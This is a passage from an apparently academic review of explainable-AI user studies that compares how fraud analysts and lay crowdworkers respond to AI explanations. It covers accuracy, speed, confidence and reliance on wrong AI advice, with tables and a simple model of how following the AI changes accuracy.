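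The list does not include either fraud experiment or the study by Weerts and colleagues. Haag excluded studies in which the same people worked both with and without explanations, because practice in one condition can affect performance in the next. This rule would have excluded all three, but Haag does not name the rejected studies, so the search may have missed them instead. The rule is reasonable, but it probably removes a disproportionate share of research on professionals, because researchers with access to only a few experts usually have each of them work in every condition.

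In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) measured how often people gave up a correct answer for an AI's wrong recommendation. They asked 200 people from the crowdwork site Prolific whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. The participants received AI recommendations, and about half also saw SHAP explanations. The researchers altered the model's inputs so that it was wrong half of the time.

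In a survey afterwards, participants rated how transparent the AI was, how competent it was and how responsible it was for the outcome. Transparency had two opposing links with following wrong advice:

- Among people who gave the AI similar ratings for competence and responsibility, those who found it more transparent followed less wrong advice (a coefficient of −0.26).
- People who found the AI more transparent also tended to rate it as more competent and more responsible, and both ratings went with following more wrong advice (a combined coefficient of +0.43).

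The second link was stronger, so people who found the AI more transparent followed more wrong advice overall. But the researchers randomised only the explanations, not how transparent people found the AI. Someone inclined to trust AI might both rate it as transparent and follow its wrong advice.

The effect of the explanations was much less clear. The published correlation implies that people who saw explanations gave up a correct answer about 1.14 times in 12 tasks, compared with 0.85 times for people who did not see them. This difference could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.14). The study therefore offers a plausible account of how explanations could increase overreliance, but only weak evidence that they did.

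### Comparing accuracy, time, confidence and reliance

Accuracy is the easiest outcome to compare. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), a more recent experiment, had participants answer a question, then see an AI's prediction, then see an explanation. Its test statistics imply about 27 participants. The table compares its results with those of the other studies that report accuracy both with the model's output alone and with an explanation added.

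| Study | Participants | Accuracy with model output alone (%) | Accuracy with an explanation added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fraud experiment | 3 analysts | 51.0 | 56.5 to 59.7 |
| Second fraud experiment | 3 analysts | 82.2 | 80.9 to 83.2 |
| Weerts and colleagues, first experiment | 102 students | 59 | 61 |
| Bansal and colleagues, beer reviews | About 100 crowdworkers per condition | 89 | 88 |
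| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* | About 27 people | 49.8 | 48.8 |

The tasks vary so much in difficulty that only the size of the change in accuracy can be compared across rows. Explanations changed accuracy by no more than about 2 percentage points, except in the first fraud experiment, where the group shown only the score did unusually badly. This small effect is the best-supported similarity between professionals and lay people, and the meta-analysis is consistent with it.

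There is much less evidence about time. Two of the three explanation methods slowed the analysts in the second fraud experiment. Weerts and colleagues could not draw a conclusion about speed, Haag did not analyse it, and Bansal and colleagues did not measure it, so no difference between analysts and lay people has been proven. The 2026 experiment by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, in which most participants were not fraud analysts, suggests that other people slow down too.

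The format of the explanation may matter more for speed than who reads it. Among the crowdworkers who told Bansal and colleagues they had used the explanations, 27% of those reading beer reviews and 32% of those reading book reviews said the highlighted words helped them read faster. The fraud analysts' explanations were in a separate panel, so they could not speed up reading in this way.

Explanations made the fraud analysts more confident than the score alone did, but not more accurate. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) asked about 300 people to predict income and reoffending. People were slightly more confident with the AI's prediction than without it, but adding explanations had no further effect on their confidence. The explanations in that study were short decision rules, not feature attributions,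 which might account for the difference.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, confidence rose over the three stages, but the explanation did not change accuracy. This resembles the analysts' result, but the significance test covers all three stages together, so the explanation may have contributed little to the rise in confidence.

Analysts and lay people both liked explanations that did not help them. The analysts rated real explanations above placebo ones, and the crowdworkers preferred hand-picked explanations to the AI's own, even though the hand-picked ones did not make them significantly more accurate.

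Reliance is the hardest outcome to compare, because the fraud experiments could not measure it directly. The lay studies could measure how often people followed the AI's advice, and their results vary:

- Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people accept wrong advice more often on two tasks and less often on the third.
- Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found no change in how often people followed the AI, but with very few participants.
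- Matschak and colleagues found a small increase that could be due to chance.

At least one of the analysts set aside explanations that made no sense, and some crowdworkers also ignored the AI. Bansal and colleagues read 409 participants' accounts of how they had used the AI, and 22% said they had mostly ignored it. The figure was 30% for the book reviews, where the AI helped least. One participant stopped taking the AI's advice after it led to two wrong answers.

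### Whether expertise explains the differences

The fraud experiments and the lay studies differ in much more than who took part.

| Study | What participants judged | What the model gave them | Feedback after each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second fraud experiment | A full transaction page; the model used 112 features | A score | No |
| Weerts and colleagues, first experiment | Five features | An alert and a confidence score | Not reported |
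| Zhang, Liao and Bellamy | Eight features | A prediction | Yes |
| Bansal and colleagues, reviews | A short text | A recommendation and its confidence | Yes |
| Matschak and colleagues | Details of a car | A recommendation | No |

Weerts and colleagues predicted that SHAP would save time and effort only when there was too much information to keep in mind at once, because it would let people focus on the few features that mattered. A transaction page in the fraud experiments fits that description far better than five census features do. Yet the analysts became slower with explanations, so having more features is evidently not enough to make explanations useful. The analysts' experience may have mattered, since a newcomer to the same page might have needed more guidance.

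A recommendation also gives people a specific answer to follow. When an AI labels a review positive and highlights the happiest sentence, the explanation supports that label. A middling fraud score and its explanation don't favor either approving or declining the transaction. Lay people might respond much as the analysts did if they saw only a score, and analysts might accept more wrong advice if the system recommended declining transactions.

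The gap between the model's accuracy and the person's also matters. In a task with two possible answers, whenever the person and the AI disagree, one of them is right. Suppose the AI alone is right in a share *b* of all cases and the person alone in a share *a*. If an explanation makes people follow the AI in an extra share *r* of their disagreements, without helping them tell good advice from bad, they gain *r* × *b* and lose *r* × *a*. Since *b* − *a* is also the difference between the two accuracies:

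change in accuracy = *r* × (AI's accuracy − person's accuracy)

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy point out that in an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, the help participants received, including explanations, made them more willing to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy still rose because the AI was far better than people at the task. The last column below shows what would happen on three tasks if people followed the AI in an extra 20% of disagreements.

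| Task | People alone (%) | AI alone (%) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews (Lai and Tan) | 51 | 87 | +7.2 |
| Census incomes (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy) | 63 | 75 | +2.4 |
| Beer reviews (Bansal and colleagues) | 82 | 84 | +0.4 |

The same uncritical change in behaviour would look like a clear success in the first study and like no effect in the third. Bansal and colleagues found this problem in eight earlier studies, where explanations improved people's performance but the AI would have done better alone. One of them is the study of anaesthesiologists, so professionals can also appear to benefit in this way.

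The merchant's model had no such advantage over the fraud analysts. According to Martin and colleagues, the model on its own would have lost at least as much revenue as the analysts did in the score arm and in all three explanation arms, so following it more closely would not have helped them much, whatever their expertise.

Researchers need to give professionals and lay people the same task to isolate the effect of expertise. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes such an experiment outside fraud, in which experienced tutors and crowdworkers judged whether a tutor's praise was appropriate. The crowdworkers followed the AI's advice more readily, which made them more accurate overall but also led them to accept more of its mistakes. The tutors sometimes rejected correct advice.

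The comparison of tutors and crowdworkers is the most direct evidence that expertise changes how people use AI advice. It fits the idea that fraud analysts would be harder to mislead than crowdworkers, but also suggests that they might ignore useful advice. Written reasons from the AI made participants more likely to accept its suggestions, whether right or wrong. The published results do not show whether the reasons affected tutors and crowdworkers differently.

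Confidence may be part of the reason. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each extra point of initial confidence was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to a conflicting recommendation. Experienced professionals may start out more confident, whether or not they are better at spotting the AI's errors.

Extra information alone may not have the same effect. In their first experiment, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy told half of the participants that the model lacked marital status, the most useful feature, which the participants could see. These participants followed the model about as often as everyone else. That was reasonable, because the model was almost as accurate without the feature. Their advantage was also only one extra fact, which is very different from years of experience.

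None of these studies reported whether explanations affected professionals and lay people differently on the same fraud task. The experiment by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues came closest because it included both fraud analysts and other people, but the researchers did not test for such a difference.
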